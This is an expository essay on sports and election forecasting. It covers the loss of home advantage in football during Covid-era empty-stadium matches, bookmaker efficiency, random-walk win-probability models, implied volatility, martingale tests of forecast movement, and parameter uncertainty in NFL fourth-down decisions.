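Elo and Glicko track each competitor's strength separately, but the loss of crowds in European football in 2020 affected every match at once. The leagues stopped in March because of Covid-19, and most finished their seasons that summer in empty stadiums. Forecasters knew when and why the change had happened, but they had fitted their models to decades of matches with crowds and had little idea how much crowds affected results.

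In *During and after COVID-19*, Schank, Voigt and Orthey (2024) report that home teams won 45% of matches and away teams 30% over eight seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. Supporters encourage the home players and may sway the referee, while visitors have to travel and play on an unfamiliar ground. Of these causes, only the supporters disappeared in 2020. But players also came back from a two-month break with little training and played in summer heat, so the missing crowds may not be the only reason for a change in results.

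### Germany's 83 matches

The Bundesliga restarted on 16 May, before any other big league. *Bookmakers' mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga* (Deutscher, Winkelmann and Ötting, 2020) reports that home teams won 43% of the season's 223 matches with crowds and 33% (27) of the 83 without. Away wins rose from 35% of matches to 45%.

If the true chance of a home win was still 43%, the share of home wins in 83 matches would have a standard error of √(0.43 × 0.57/83), or 5.4 percentage points, so a drop of ten points is less than two standard errors. But home teams had won almost 50% of matches in the last nine rounds of the five previous seasons. Compared with that baseline, the drop is 17 points, which is nearly three standard errors even after allowing for chance in the baseline.

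Hill and Van Yperen (2021), in *Losing the Home Field Advantage When Playing Behind Closed Doors During COVID-19*, tested whether chance could explain home teams' results in the 416 matches played without crowds in the top divisions of Germany, Spain, England and Italy. They drew a million random samples of the same size from four earlier seasons and counted how often home teams did as badly. German home teams won 44% of the points, and only 0.1% of the samples were that low. The share of samples as low as the actual result was 10% for Spain, 27% for Italy and 47% for England. Germany still stands out, even allowing for it being the most extreme of the four leagues. But German home teams were already winning less often than usual before the crowds left, and the comparison with earlier seasons includes that decline in the change.

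### Seventeen leagues

Most early studies pooled several leagues and reported a single drop in home advantage. Benz and Lopez (2020), in *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic*, used five seasons of results to estimate the change separately for 17 leagues in 13 countries. They used bivariate Poisson regression, which models both teams' goals together. The logarithm of the home team's expected goals is the sum of a league average, the home team's attack, the weakness of the visitors' defence and a home advantage, which takes one value before the league's restart and another afterwards. Because the method is Bayesian, it also gives a probability that home advantage fell.

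The table converts their estimates for eight of the leagues into the percentage of extra goals a team should score because it is at home.

| League | Matches before | Matches after | Extra home goals before | Extra home goals after | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 867 | 63 | 17% | −18% | 0.999 |
| Germany | 1,448 | 82 | 27% | −2% | 0.995 |
| Greece | 1,168 | 58 | 51% | 18% | 0.972 |
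| Spain | 1,790 | 110 | 36% | 16% | 0.959 |
| England | 1,808 | 92 | 28% | 30% | 0.416 |
| Germany, second tier | 1,449 | 81 | 21% | 28% | 0.266 |
| Italy | 1,776 | 124 | 23% | 34% | 0.125 |
| Switzerland | 836 | 65 | 20% | 44% | 0.043 |

Home advantage fell in 11 of the 17 leagues and rose in six. Benz and Lopez conclude that the change was not uniform, but part of the variation must be luck. Home advantage doubled in Switzerland, for example, and it is hard to see why empty stadiums would cause that. On the model's logarithmic scale, the 17 changes have a standard deviation of 0.14. Chance errors alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.10, judging from the probabilities in the last column and the equivalent figures for the other leagues. The leagues probably did differ, but about half of the variance in the changes is noise.

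Larger samples show a smaller and more certain effect. CIES Football Observatory's *What about the home advantage after the COVID-19 pandemic?* covers 63 leagues worldwide, where home wins fell from 44.3% to 42.2% of matches. They fell in 41 of the leagues; if nothing had changed, the chance of a fall in at least that many would be about 1 in 100. Sors, Grassi and colleagues (2022), in *A complete season with attendance restrictions confirms the relevant contribution of spectators*, counted 3,898 matches from the whole 2020–21 season in the top two divisions of England, Spain, Italy, Germany and France. Nine-tenths of these matches had no spectators. Home teams won 40.8%, compared with 44.7% over five seasons with crowds. That drop is less than half the size of the German one in 2020, but more than four standard errors.

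Some home advantage therefore survived without crowds. *Do Fans Impact Sports Outcomes?*, which also examines the quality of teams' chances, attributes 35% to 45% of home advantage to travel and familiarity with the ground.

### The next season, and the return of crowds

The drop in German home wins did not last, although most matches were still played without spectators. Schank and colleagues compared each period with the 2018–19 season, adjusting for which teams played. A home win was 13 percentage points less likely in the last nine rounds of 2019–20 (standard error 6) and 1 point less likely in 2020–21 (standard error 4), when only 37 of the 306 matches had spectators.

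They suggest that teams may have become used to the silence, or that the spring's results came from the general disruption of lockdown. England's Premier League showed the opposite pattern. Home advantage there did not shrink in the summer of 2020, but in 2020–21 home teams won fewer matches than visitors. If players only needed time to get used to empty grounds, English home teams should have suffered first and recovered later.

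In *Home advantage what's changed since covid*, Jackson measures home advantage by dividing home wins by away wins. In the Premier League, this ratio averaged 1.68 before 2020 and fell to 0.94 in 2020–21. He concludes that home advantage in that league is due solely to the fans. The 2020–21 ratio is based on about 300 matches that had a winner, so its 95% range is roughly 0.75 to 1.2. That range excludes 1.68 but includes values slightly above 1, so a small home advantage from other causes is still possible. In the three divisions below, the ratio fell to about 1.2, which means home teams kept some of their advantage.

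After crowds returned in August 2021, Herman (2021) reported that home advantage appeared to have returned to the Premier League, because home teams had won 40% of the first 70 matches and visitors 31%. That nine-point gap has a standard error of ten points, but his conclusion held over the full season, with 163 home wins and 129 away wins. Jackson finds the ratio back at its old level a year later. Bundesliga home advantage was also normal in 2022–23 and 2023–24. During the partial reopening of 2021–22, German home teams did best in stadiums between a quarter and three-quarters full, where they were 12 percentage points more likely to win than in fuller ones. Schank and colleagues take this as a sign that crowds matter most to teams no longer used to them, but the standard error is 6.6 points.

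### How long a shift takes to show

After the German restart, a forecaster could go wrong by trusting recent results too much. Home teams won only 11 of the 54 matches in the first six rounds without spectators. A forecaster who used only those results would have given the home team a 20% chance of winning the next match. Home teams then won 16 of the other 29 matches without crowds, or 55%.

A longer memory reduces this noise but keeps results from conditions that no longer apply. Suppose a forecaster estimates the league's rate of home wins from the last *n* matches, and the true rate suddenly drops. After 83 more matches, a memory of 83 matches contains only new results, while a memory of five Bundesliga seasons (1,530 matches) is still 95% old results. The table gives the typical size of the forecaster's error at that point, in percentage points, from chance and lag combined.

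| Matches remembered | Error if nothing changed | Error after a 10-point drop | Error after a 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 306 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 4.1 |
| 1,530 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 4.0 |

The short memory is best after a drop of ten points. After a drop of four points, about what the large samples show, it is the worst of the three, even though all its matches come from the new conditions. Time-weighting like that used by Dixon and Coles gives old matches gradually less weight, but it involves the same compromise. Home advantage is also easier to estimate than a single club's strength, because it can be estimated from every match in the league, while a club plays only 34 or 38 matches a year.

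A forecaster who expects sudden shifts can model them. A change-point model gives the probability one value before some date and another afterwards. Benz and Lopez knew the date, so they only had to estimate the two values. A forecaster who doesn't know the date has to weigh every possible one. A regime-switching model also allows conditions to change back, as they did when crowds returned.

Let *w* be the forecaster's probability that the new regime was in force at the last match. Between matches, the old regime gives way to the new one with probability *h*, and the new one reverts with probability *r*. Before the next match, his probability for the new regime is therefore *u* = (1 − *r*)*w* + *h*(1 − *w*). Once he knows the result, it becomes

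*w*′ = *u* · f_new / (*u* · f_new + (1 − *u*) · f_old),

where f_new and f_old are the probabilities that the two regimes gave to that result. Setting *r* to zero turns this into a change-point model.

With a known date, both *h* and *r* can be zero after the restart. If the probability of a home win is 43% under the old regime and 33% under the new one, each home win multiplies the odds on the new regime by 0.33/0.43, or 0.77, and any other result multiplies them by 0.67/0.57, or 1.18. Together, the 27 home wins and 56 other results in Germany multiply the odds by 6.7, so a forecaster who started at even odds would end the season 87% sure of the new regime. Multiplying the odds by 20 would typically take about 140 matches, or 16 rounds. If the drop were only from 45% to 41%, it would take about 920 matches, or three full seasons.

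A change is much harder to detect when its date is unknown, because slumps also occur by chance. With a constant 43% chance of a home win, a block of 83 matches contains 27 or fewer home wins about 3.5% of the time. Ten Bundesliga seasons contain 37 such blocks, so a forecaster who checked them all should expect about one false alarm. The German figures were worth taking seriously in June 2020 because the slump began on the day the crowds disappeared.

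### A forecast split between two regimes

Before the 2020–21 season, a forecaster might reasonably have thought the chance of a home win was equally likely to be 43% or 33%. His forecast for the opening match would be the average, 38%, which is all he would need to bet on that match alone. One result would hardly change his forecast for the next match, which would rise to 38.7% after a home win and fall to 37.6% after any other result.

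Over the season's 306 matches, the expected number of home wins is 116 whether the forecaster is sure the probability is 38% or divided between the two regimes. If he is sure, the standard deviation is 8.5. If he is divided, the variance formula from the boxes adds 306² × 0.05² = 234 for his doubt about the regime, and the standard deviation rises to 17.5.

The divided forecast also has a different shape, with one peak near 132 home wins and another near 101. It puts the chance of 110 to 122 home wins at 14%, compared with 56% if the home-win probability were known to be 38%. The chance of 100 or fewer is 24%, compared with 3%. A simulation of the season therefore has to draw the regime once and use it for every match, as it would with an uncertain team rating.

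The season ended with 129 home wins, or 42% of matches. The chance of at least 129 home wins was 32% under the divided forecast and 7.5% under the single figure. If the two regimes are the only possibilities and the same one held all season, this result multiplies the odds on the 43% regime by about 250.

### Were the bookmakers slow?

Deutscher and colleagues argue that bookmakers failed to adjust. Using the average odds of at least 30 bookmakers per match, they found that betting on every away team in the 83 matches would have made a profit of 14.7% on the money staked, while betting on every home team would have lost 33.8%. They found no sign that the odds improved from round to round. The bookmakers' margin stayed at 4.8%, although the uncertainty about their estimates had surely grown.

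The 14.7% profit is about one standard error from zero, because it comes from 37 winning bets with average odds of about 2.57, and the standard error of the return is at least 14 percentage points. The loss on home bets is stronger evidence, as it is between two and three standard errors worse than the usual loss. In a regression, Deutscher and colleagues find a shift from home to away bets of 3.2 standard errors, but they treat the home and away bets on each match as independent. Since the two bets cannot both win, the real standard error is about a quarter larger, which reduces the shift to about 2.5 standard errors.

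Meier, Flepp and Franck (2021), in *Are sports betting markets semistrong efficient?*, studied several top leagues and included betting exchanges, where customers bet against each other. They too found that prices overstated home teams' chances at first, and that a bettor could have profited for more than a month, but their main results came mostly from the German matches.

*The Wisdom of No Crowds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2022) provides the evidence that bookmakers adjusted quickly. It covers 4,338 matches in Germany, Italy, England and Spain, 1,862 of them with few or no spectators, and uses Asian handicap betting, in which the bookmaker gives the weaker team an imaginary head start in goals to make the two sides about equally likely to win the bet. The size of the head start therefore shows the goal difference the bookmaker expects. Bookmakers cut their estimate of home advantage by about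 0.10 goals in the first 40 matches without crowds, and by 0.15, or about half, over the whole period. In the actual results, home advantage fell by 0.13 goals, with a standard error of 0.05.

After 80 and 120 matches, however, the results suggested that home advantage had fallen by more than half a goal, enough to put home teams at a clear disadvantage. Bookmakers barely changed their odds, and later results brought the estimate back towards theirs. Hegarty and Whelan see this as good judgement. Fischer and Haucap (2021), in *COVID-19, Home Advantage in Professional Soccer, and Betting Market Efficiency*, see the same rigidity as a failure to learn. In the Bundesliga odds they examined, the chance of a home win fell by about 2 percentage points at the restart and stayed there through 43 rounds, whatever the results.

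Their own figures show that learning quickly would have been risky. Bets on every Bundesliga away team earned 16.2% in the spring of 2020 and lost 15.7% in the following season. In Germany's second division, where home wins rose slightly after the restart, away bets lost 17.8% even in the spring. A bettor who had discovered the away-team strategy in June and kept using it would have lost more than he had won, since the following season had over three times as many matches.

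Neither side has enough matches to settle the question. The case for mispricing depends mainly on 83 matches in one league. The case for quick adjustment draws on over 1,800, but most of them were played after the disputed weeks. Even with that many matches, the 95% range for the reduction in home advantage is 0.03 to 0.23 goals, or from a tenth to almost nine-tenths of the home advantage Hegarty and Whelan estimate for matches with crowds.

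How far a sensible bookmaker should have moved his odds depends on what he believed beforehand, and he had little evidence to go on. Hegarty and Whelan cite an earlier study of 160 matches behind closed doors, mostly played as punishments for fans' misbehaviour, which put the loss at 0.11 goals with a standard error of 0.15. If he expected the chance of a home win to drop by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and then saw a 10-point drop with a standard error of 5.4, weighting the two by their precision gives a revised estimate of about 4.7 points. He should therefore have moved his odds slightly further than the bookmakers did. If the extra 1.7 points all went to away wins priced at 35%, a bettor who spotted the error would have had an advantage of about 5% before the margin, and the margin of 4.8% would have cancelled nearly all of that.

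## The volatility of a Super Bowl

Bookmakers had weeks to revise their view of home advantage in 2020, but during a game bettors revise the odds within seconds as the lead changes and time runs out. The score margin and the chance of winning each have their own volatility. In this section, σ is the volatility of the margin, in points over a whole game. The volatility of the chance of winning needs a separate measure, and a dispute over election forecasts was largely about the difference between these two kinds of volatility.

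### A random walk for the score

In 1994 Hal Stern, who later worked with Glickman on the model of NFL scores, proposed treating a team's lead as a random walk. Let the game run from time 0 to time 1, and let *X*(*t*) be the lead at time *t*, negative if the team is behind. Then

*X*(*t*) = μ*t* + σ*B*(*t*).

The drift μ is the number of points by which the team should win on average. *B*(*t*) is Brownian motion, the path that a coin-tossing walk approaches as its steps become very small and very frequent. Luck up to time *t* has a standard deviation of σ√*t*, so the final margin follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of winning is the part of that curve above zero:

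*p* = Φ(μ/σ).

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. It is 0.50 for *z* = 0, 0.84 for *z* = 1 and 0.98 for *z* = 2. A team whose expected margin equals one standard deviation therefore wins 84% of the time.

If the team leads by *l* points at time *t*, its chance becomes

*p* = Φ((*l* + μ(1 − *t*)) / (σ√(1 − *t*))).

The numerator is the expected final margin, and the denominator measures how much luck could still change it. *Converting College Football Point Spread Differentials to Probabilities* (2022) puts σ for American football at about 13.5 points. With that value, a team leading an equal opponent by 7 points at half-time has a 77% chance of winning. The same lead with five minutes left gives it a 96% chance.

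Stern's model fitted 493 professional basketball games well. It suits basketball because the lead changes in many small steps. According to *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (2015), an average NBA game has 93.6 baskets worth about two points each, while an NFL game has fewer than eight scores worth an average of 5.4 points. Because football scores are few and large, teams win by exactly seven points far more often than by exactly five, and a smooth bell curve doesn't capture this. The model is therefore more reliable for estimating the chance of winning than the chance of a particular margin.

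Two favourites can have the same chance of winning even when their games differ in expected margin (μ) and volatility (σ). Suppose one team is expected to win by 4 points, with σ at 10.4, and another by 6 points, with σ at 15.6. The ratio μ/σ is 0.385 for both, so each has a 65% chance of winning.

| Chance that the favourite… | μ = 4, σ = 10.4 | μ = 6, σ = 15.6 |
|---|---|---|
| wins | 0.65 | 0.65 |
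| wins by more than 14 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| loses by more than 14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| wins after leading by 7 at half-time | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| wins after trailing by 7 at half-time | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Someone betting on the winner before the game needs only the 65%. A bookmaker who takes bets on the margin, or who has to quote new odds at half-time, also needs σ. But the win probability is no more volatile in the second game than in the first, because leads are typically 50% larger and each point changes the probability by two-thirds as much.

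### Recovering σ from two prices

Polson and Stern (2015), in *The implied volatility of a sports game*, estimated σ from betting prices. The point spread is the head start that makes a bet on either team roughly even, so it estimates μ. The odds on winning give *p*. Turning the formula around gives

σ = μ / Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The result is called the implied volatility, a term from option trading, where traders infer how much they collectively expect a share price to move from what they pay for options on it.

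Polson and Stern used the example of Super Bowl XLVII, the NFL championship game of February 2013, between the San Francisco 49ers and the Baltimore Ravens. The Ravens were 4-point underdogs. A bettor had to stake $175 to win $100 on San Francisco, while a $100 bet on Baltimore would win $155. Polson and Stern converted these odds to probabilities of 0.686 and 0.392, took a midpoint to remove the bookmaker's margin, and gave Baltimore a 0.353 chance of winning. This implied a σ of 10.6 points, which they called historically low, since 13 to 14 is typical. They suggested that a close contest might be less volatile than usual.

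The low figure comes from an arithmetic error. San Francisco's implied probability was 175/275, or 0.636 rather than 0.686. Baltimore's chance was therefore 0.378, which agrees with the opening price of 0.38 on the betting exchange TradeSports, and σ was 12.9, close to normal. The overround also falls from 7.8% to 2.8%.

A five-point error in one probability changed σ by more than two points because the teams were close. With a spread of 4, moving the spread by half a point changes σ by 1.6. With a spread of zero and even odds, the formula becomes 0/0 and the prices contain no information about σ. Implied volatility is more useful when there is a clear favourite. Polson and Stern mention pairs of college basketball games where the heavy favourites have the same odds of winning but very different spreads, which suggests that bettors expect one game to be more volatile than the other.

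Baltimore led 21–6 at half-time. Their expected final margin was 13 points, the 15-point lead minus half the original 4-point handicap. With σ at 10.6, the model gave them a 0.96 chance of winning, while the TradeSports price implied 0.90. Polson and Stern calculated that the market price implied a σ of about 14 and took this to mean that bettors expected a more volatile second half. They added that someone who trusted the pre-game volatility should have backed Baltimore. With the corrected σ of 12.9, the model gives 0.92, which removes most of the disagreement with the market and most of the reason to bet.

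The price still swung widely in the second half. Baltimore returned the opening kickoff for a touchdown, and its price rose to 0.95. Then the stadium lost power for 34 minutes, during which bettors traded 42,760 contracts and the price fell by one point. San Francisco came back, and late in the game it had four plays from close to the goal line to take the lead. Baltimore's price fell to about 0.30. San Francisco failed to score, and Baltimore won 34–31.

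Implied volatility is defined differently in sports with few scores. *The Market for English Premier League (EPL) Odds* (2016) defines it as the square root of the number of goals the two teams together are expected to score in the rest of the match. If bettors did not revise their expectations, it would decline steadily towards zero. In the match the paper examines, it jumped when goals were scored, including two in the last 15 minutes, because bettors changed how many more goals they expected.

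### How far a forecast should move

A well-formed probability has no predictable drift. If a forecaster says 0.90 now and expects on average to say 0.85 in ten minutes, he should say 0.85 now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. This property determines how large the changes should be on average, but not the direction of the next change.

Let *p*_t be the forecast at step *t*. Since the average of *p*_{t+1}, given what the forecaster knows at step *t*, is *p*_t,

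E[(*p*_{t+1} − *p*_t)²] = E[*p*_{t+1}²] − E[*p*_t²].

Adding this up over all the steps cancels everything on the right except the last term and the first. The last forecast, once the result is known, is 1 or 0, so its square equals itself and has the same mean as the starting forecast *p*. The expected sum of squared changes is therefore *p* − *p*², or

*p*(1 − *p*).

For a 65% favourite, the expected sum of the squared changes in the forecast is 0.2275, which is also the expected Brier score of a 65% forecast. If the forecaster doesn't update until the game ends, the forecast makes one jump, and the square of that jump is its Brier score. Updating during the game replaces that jump with smaller changes, but the expected sum of their squares is the same.

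Polson and Stern report Baltimore's prices, in order, as 0.38, 0.90, 0.95, 0.94, 0.30 and finally 1. The squared changes add up to 1.17, five times the expected 0.236. Part of the excess arises because these prices were picked afterwards, at the game's turning points. A fair count would use times fixed in advance, and even then one game would prove little. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a sound forecast starting at 50% will exceed a total of 2.69 at most one time in twenty. Their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31.

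With many events, this comparison can be used to test forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin call *p*(1 − *p*) the uncertainty of a forecast. For each event, they add up the squared changes in the forecast and subtract the fall in uncertainty over the same period. They then check whether the average difference across events is zero. They don't need to know what news the forecaster received or how he should have interpreted it. If the squared changes total 1.20 times the total fall in uncertainty, the forecasts moved 20% too much.

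| Forecasts | Events | Observations | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers on world politics, 2011–14 | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs baseball win probabilities, 2006–10 | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair prices during sports events, 2006–14 | 286,257 | 7.4 million | 1.05 |

The volunteers changed their minds too much, and the same people did so repeatedly. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the other. FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site, estimates a team's chances from past games in similar situations, and its forecasts moved too little.

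On Betfair, a British betting exchange, very small trades caused much of the excess. After Augenblick and Rabin removed them, the ratio fell to 1.01 overall but was still 1.16 for American football. When they removed more of the small trades, the football ratio fell to 1.07. Random errors in the prices could produce an excess of this size. An error with a standard deviation of one percentage point adds an average of 0.0002 to each squared change. With one price a minute over a three-hour game, this comes to 0.036, or about 16% of the movement expected for a 65% favourite.

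The test misses some errors. A forecaster who starts at 60% when the true chance is 50%, and then updates correctly, passes almost as often as one who makes no error. A calibrated forecaster can also fail the test. If he remembers only the latest piece of news, he may be right 70% of the time when he says 70%, but his forecasts swing back and forth and he never becomes surer. Later work tries to find where the excess arises. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sorts changes in belief by the time left before the outcome, as a rough guide to how informative the news was.

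### Atlanta's 25-point lead

In Super Bowl LI, in February 2017, the Atlanta Falcons led the New England Patriots 28–3 in the third quarter and lost 34–28 in overtime. theScore's *Falcons blew 98 percent odds of winning Super Bowl LI* (2017) reports that ESPN gave Atlanta a 96.4% chance of winning at 28–3 with 8:30 left in the quarter. About two and a half minutes later, with the score unchanged, the statistics site Pro Football Reference put their chance at 99.9%, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Stern's formula, with Atlanta as 3-point underdogs and σ at 13.5, gives 99.8% at the earlier moment and 99.9% at the later one. The Washington Times (2017) reported that ESPN's figure rose to 98.9% after New England's first touchdown, because by then only 17 minutes remained.

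The lead looked just as safe in the historical record. NBC Sports' *Before Super Bowl LI, teams won 99.8% of games they led by* (2017) counts six defeats in 2,655 games for teams that had led by 25 or more points. That count includes teams that built their lead in the closing minutes, so it understates the risk for a team with more than a third of the game left.

A collapse from 99% should be rare for any one team, but a league plays many games. Suppose the forecasts are calibrated at every moment and move smoothly, so that they pass through 99% instead of jumping over it. A team that starts with chance *p* reaches 99% with probability *p*/0.99. It can't win without getting there, and once there it wins 99% of the time, which must average out to *p*. One in a hundred of the teams that reach 99% then lose. The other team starts at 1 − *p*, and the same reasoning applies to it, so the chance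 that either side reaches 99% and loses is

0.01 × (*p* + 1 − *p*)/0.99 = 1/99.

In about 1% of games, or roughly three in a 285-game NFL season, the loser had at some point reached a 99% chance of winning. For any level *x* above both teams' starting chances, the share of games in which the loser had reached *x* is 1/*x* − 1. This equals one half at *x* = 2/3, so in half of all even games the loser was at some point a two-to-one favourite. In *A Paradox of Blown Leads*, Pipping and Wyner (2025) found that almost exactly half the losers had reached 67% in 645 NFL games between closely matched teams.

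Atlanta's defeat ended a season with several such collapses. The Ringer's *The Real Super Bowl Loser?* (2017) lists three others from Pro Football Reference's figures: the San Diego Chargers lost from 99.9% and from 99.8%, and the Indianapolis Colts from 99%. Four collapses from 99% or above in 267 games is unremarkable, since the expected number is 2.7 and four or more would occur by chance in over a quarter of seasons. But three of the four were from 99.8% or above, which is harder to attribute to chance. A calibrated model should have about one collapse from that level every two seasons, and three or more in only about 2% of seasons. That 2% overstates the evidence, because people noticed the season for its strangeness, but there is other evidence that the model was overconfident. Konstantinos Pelechrinis of the University of Pittsburgh told The Ringer that he had found 50 games that season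 in which Pro Football Reference gave a team 98%, and that those teams won only 80% of them. That is ten defeats, where a calibrated model would have had about one.

The league's own model may have had the opposite fault. NFL Football Operations' *The Biggest NFL Comebacks of the Last Decade* (2019) ranks four comebacks as less likely than New England's, the most extreme at 1 in 252. A decade has about 2,660 games. If the forecasts were smooth and calibrated, about ten losing teams should have had at least a 251 in 252 chance of winning at some point, but the list has only one.

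But real forecasts jump. After a touchdown, a team's chance of winning might go straight from 96% to 99.6%, which makes a later defeat less likely than the smooth calculation assumes. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) allowed for these jumps in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, using 1,848 NFL games from 2018 to 2024. When a team first crossed 99% on ESPN's feed, its average implied chance of losing was 0.5%, but 1.6% of those teams lost. That is about four collapses in a 285-game season, instead of the one to two expected from a calibrated feed. The gap of 1.1 percentage points has a 95% range of 0.2 to 2.2, so the feed was probably overconfident near the top, as models fitted to limited play-by-play data can be. A test over the whole range of the highest win probabilities that losing teams reached detected no problem with the NFL forecasts.

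Basketball gave clearer evidence because the NBA sample had 8,276 games. Teams lost 6.5% of the time after first crossing a 95% win probability, compared with an implied 4.2%. One of these games was Chicago's loss to the Los Angeles Lakers in November 2019, after ESPN had put Chicago's chance of winning at 96.9%. The losing team should reach that level in 3.2% of games, or about 40 times in a 1,230-game NBA season.

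### Whether uncertain elections belong near 50%

Nassim Taleb, a former option trader, objected to forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election that gave Donald Trump a 0.1% to 3% chance, or that fell from 48% to 15% in one revision. *Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) treats a forecast as the price of a binary option, which pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. More uncertainty about the underlying quantity, here the vote share, pushes this price towards 50% and makes it "less variable" over the time remaining, which Taleb calls a standard result in finance. In his model, the estimated vote share moves randomly between 0 and 1 without drift. When its volatility is high, the forecast stays close to 50% and barely responds to the polls.

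In Stern's formula, too, the probability for any given lead moves closer to 50% as volatility (σ) rises. If two teams are equally good, a 7-point half-time lead gives the leader an 83% chance of winning when σ is 10.4, 74% when it is 15.6 and 54% when it is 100. For the same reason, an election forecaster who believes that opinion could still shift a lot should not give a candidate with a small lead a 98% chance of winning.

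In *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, Clayton (2019) attacked the claim about variability. Higher volatility makes a given lead less secure, but it also produces larger leads. In an even contest that follows a random walk, if the final margin has standard deviation σ, the lead at halfway has standard deviation σ/√2, and so does the change still to come. The forecast is Φ of the lead divided by the standard deviation of the remaining change, so σ cancels. The halfway forecast is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and has a 10% chance of being above 90%, whether the polls move by a whole point a day or by a millionth of one. The two 65% favourites earlier had equally volatile forecasts for the same reason.

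Clayton adds that a forecaster who updates consistently produces a martingale, whatever he believes about the polls. An investor who disagrees with the forecaster may make money on average, but only by taking a risk. Arbitrage, a profit without risk, would require the forecaster to give zero probability to something that could happen, or a positive probability to something that could not. Clayton also objects that the true vote share doesn't behave like a share price, because nobody can observe it before election day; they see only polls.

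The size of the 2016 swings supports him. He says FiveThirtyEight's forecast for Hillary Clinton ranged from 55% to 85% over the last five months. The square of one move across that range is 0.09, while the squared moves of a sound forecast starting at 70% should add up to 0.21 on average by the end. The square of the fall from 48% to 15% is 0.11. A sound forecast can make either move without exceeding its expected total.

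Taleb and Madeka (2019), in *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, replied that Clayton had looked at the wrong distribution. Clayton had asked how the forecast might vary as seen from the start of the campaign, but they argued that a trader prices the option today, using today's polls, so only future volatility matters. They denied that Taleb wanted every forecast to be 50%, saying he had described only a "headwind" in that direction. They added that Taleb's paper had never mentioned FiveThirtyEight, and that the problem with the site's forecasts was their abrupt changes over short periods, not their range over five months.

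They also described a way to exploit a forecaster who moves too much and is willing to trade at his own probabilities. The trader sells when the forecast is above its starting value and buys when it is below, in proportion to the distance. If he holds 2(*p*₀ − *p*_t) contracts at each step, his total profit is

(sum of squared changes) − (final outcome − *p*₀)².

For a forecast that starts at 50%, the second term is always 0.25, so the profit equals Augenblick and Rabin's excess movement. With Baltimore's six prices, the trader would have made $0.79 on contracts that pay $1. If the price had climbed steadily from 0.38 to 1, he would have lost nearly $0.38. These gains and losses average out to zero if the forecasts are sound. The strategy therefore makes money when forecasts move too much, but only on average over many events. It is risk-free only if the trader knows in advance that the movement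 will be large enough.

Taleb and Madeka successfully defend Taleb's argument about a given lead, which Clayton had accepted from the beginning. Their reply doesn't successfully defend the claim that greater uncertainty makes a forecast less variable. As Clayton points out, forecasts would stay near 50% only if the forecaster kept assuming more volatility than the polls went on to show, and such a forecaster would be adjusting the forecasts too little.

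A better criticism of the 2016 forecasters is that they assumed too little volatility. Clayton himself wrote in the magazine Nautilus that one could probably argue that they underestimated the chance of extreme events. Suppose a forecaster of an even contest uses a σ two-thirds of its true size. Halfway through, he will put each side above 90% about 20% of the time, twice as often as he should, and when he says exactly 90% the true chance is 80%. Counting only the changes from the start to the halfway point and from there to the result, his forecasts move 17% too much on average. But the total varies so much between contests that it would take about 70 elections for an excess of this size to reach two standard errors. That is nearly three centuries of American presidential elections, or about five weeks of NFL games.

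## Fourth-down decisions in American football

A coach can also use win probabilities like those ESPN published during Atlanta's collapse to compare his team's chance of winning after each option. These chances often differ by only one or two percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters to a spectator, but it can reverse the coach's choice. The estimates are uncertain because analysts fit their models to a limited number of past games, a problem known as parameter uncertainty.

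A team with the ball has four attempts, or downs, to advance ten yards, and earns four more if it succeeds. On fourth down it has three options. It can run a normal play, called "going for it", and give up the ball at that spot if the play falls short. It can try a field goal, worth three points, if it is close enough. Or it can punt, which gives the ball away but makes the opponents start farther back.

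Public models value going for it at

*p* × (chance of winning after a success) + (1 − *p*) × (chance of winning after a failure),

where *p* is the chance of gaining the yards. They value the two kicks in a similar way and recommend the option with the highest total. Ben Baldwin, an analyst, runs an automated account that posts these recommendations during games. theScore's *How to think about football and analytics like a coach* reproduces one from December 2021, when the Los Angeles Chargers were five yards from Kansas City's goal line. It was a "strong" recommendation to go for it, with a gain of 3.1 percentage points over kicking and no statement of uncertainty.

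Most gaps are smaller than that. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, estimated the gain from the best option on every NFL fourth down from 2018 to 2022. The gain was under one percentage point in 44% of cases and under four in 87%.

### A simplified game with known probabilities

Nobody can check a model's win probabilities against the true ones in real football, because each game shows only who won. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, therefore invented a game whose true win probabilities they could calculate. The ball starts in the middle of a field four yards long, and each play moves it one yard left or right with equal probability. When it reaches an end, one team scores a point and the ball returns to the middle. The game lasts 56 plays, the average number of first downs in an NFL game. The team in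 front at the end wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. The score follows a random walk, as in Stern's model, and working backwards from the last play gives the exact chance of winning in every situation.

They simulated 4,101 games, the number of NFL games with a winner in the 2006 to 2021 seasons. They trained XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small decision trees, to predict the winner from the time, the field position and the score. They repeated this 100 times and compared the estimates with the truth.

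The data contain about 230,000 plays, but all 56 plays of a game are labeled with the same result, even if chance decided it. For estimating an average, such as how often the first team wins, those 56 plays count as only one observation. They are more useful to a win-probability model because they come from different situations and so inform different parts of the curve. To measure how much more useful, Brill and colleagues built data sets in which every play came from a separate game. The 230,000 clustered plays gave the same accuracy as about 128,000 independent ones, so the effective sample size was 56% of the actual number.

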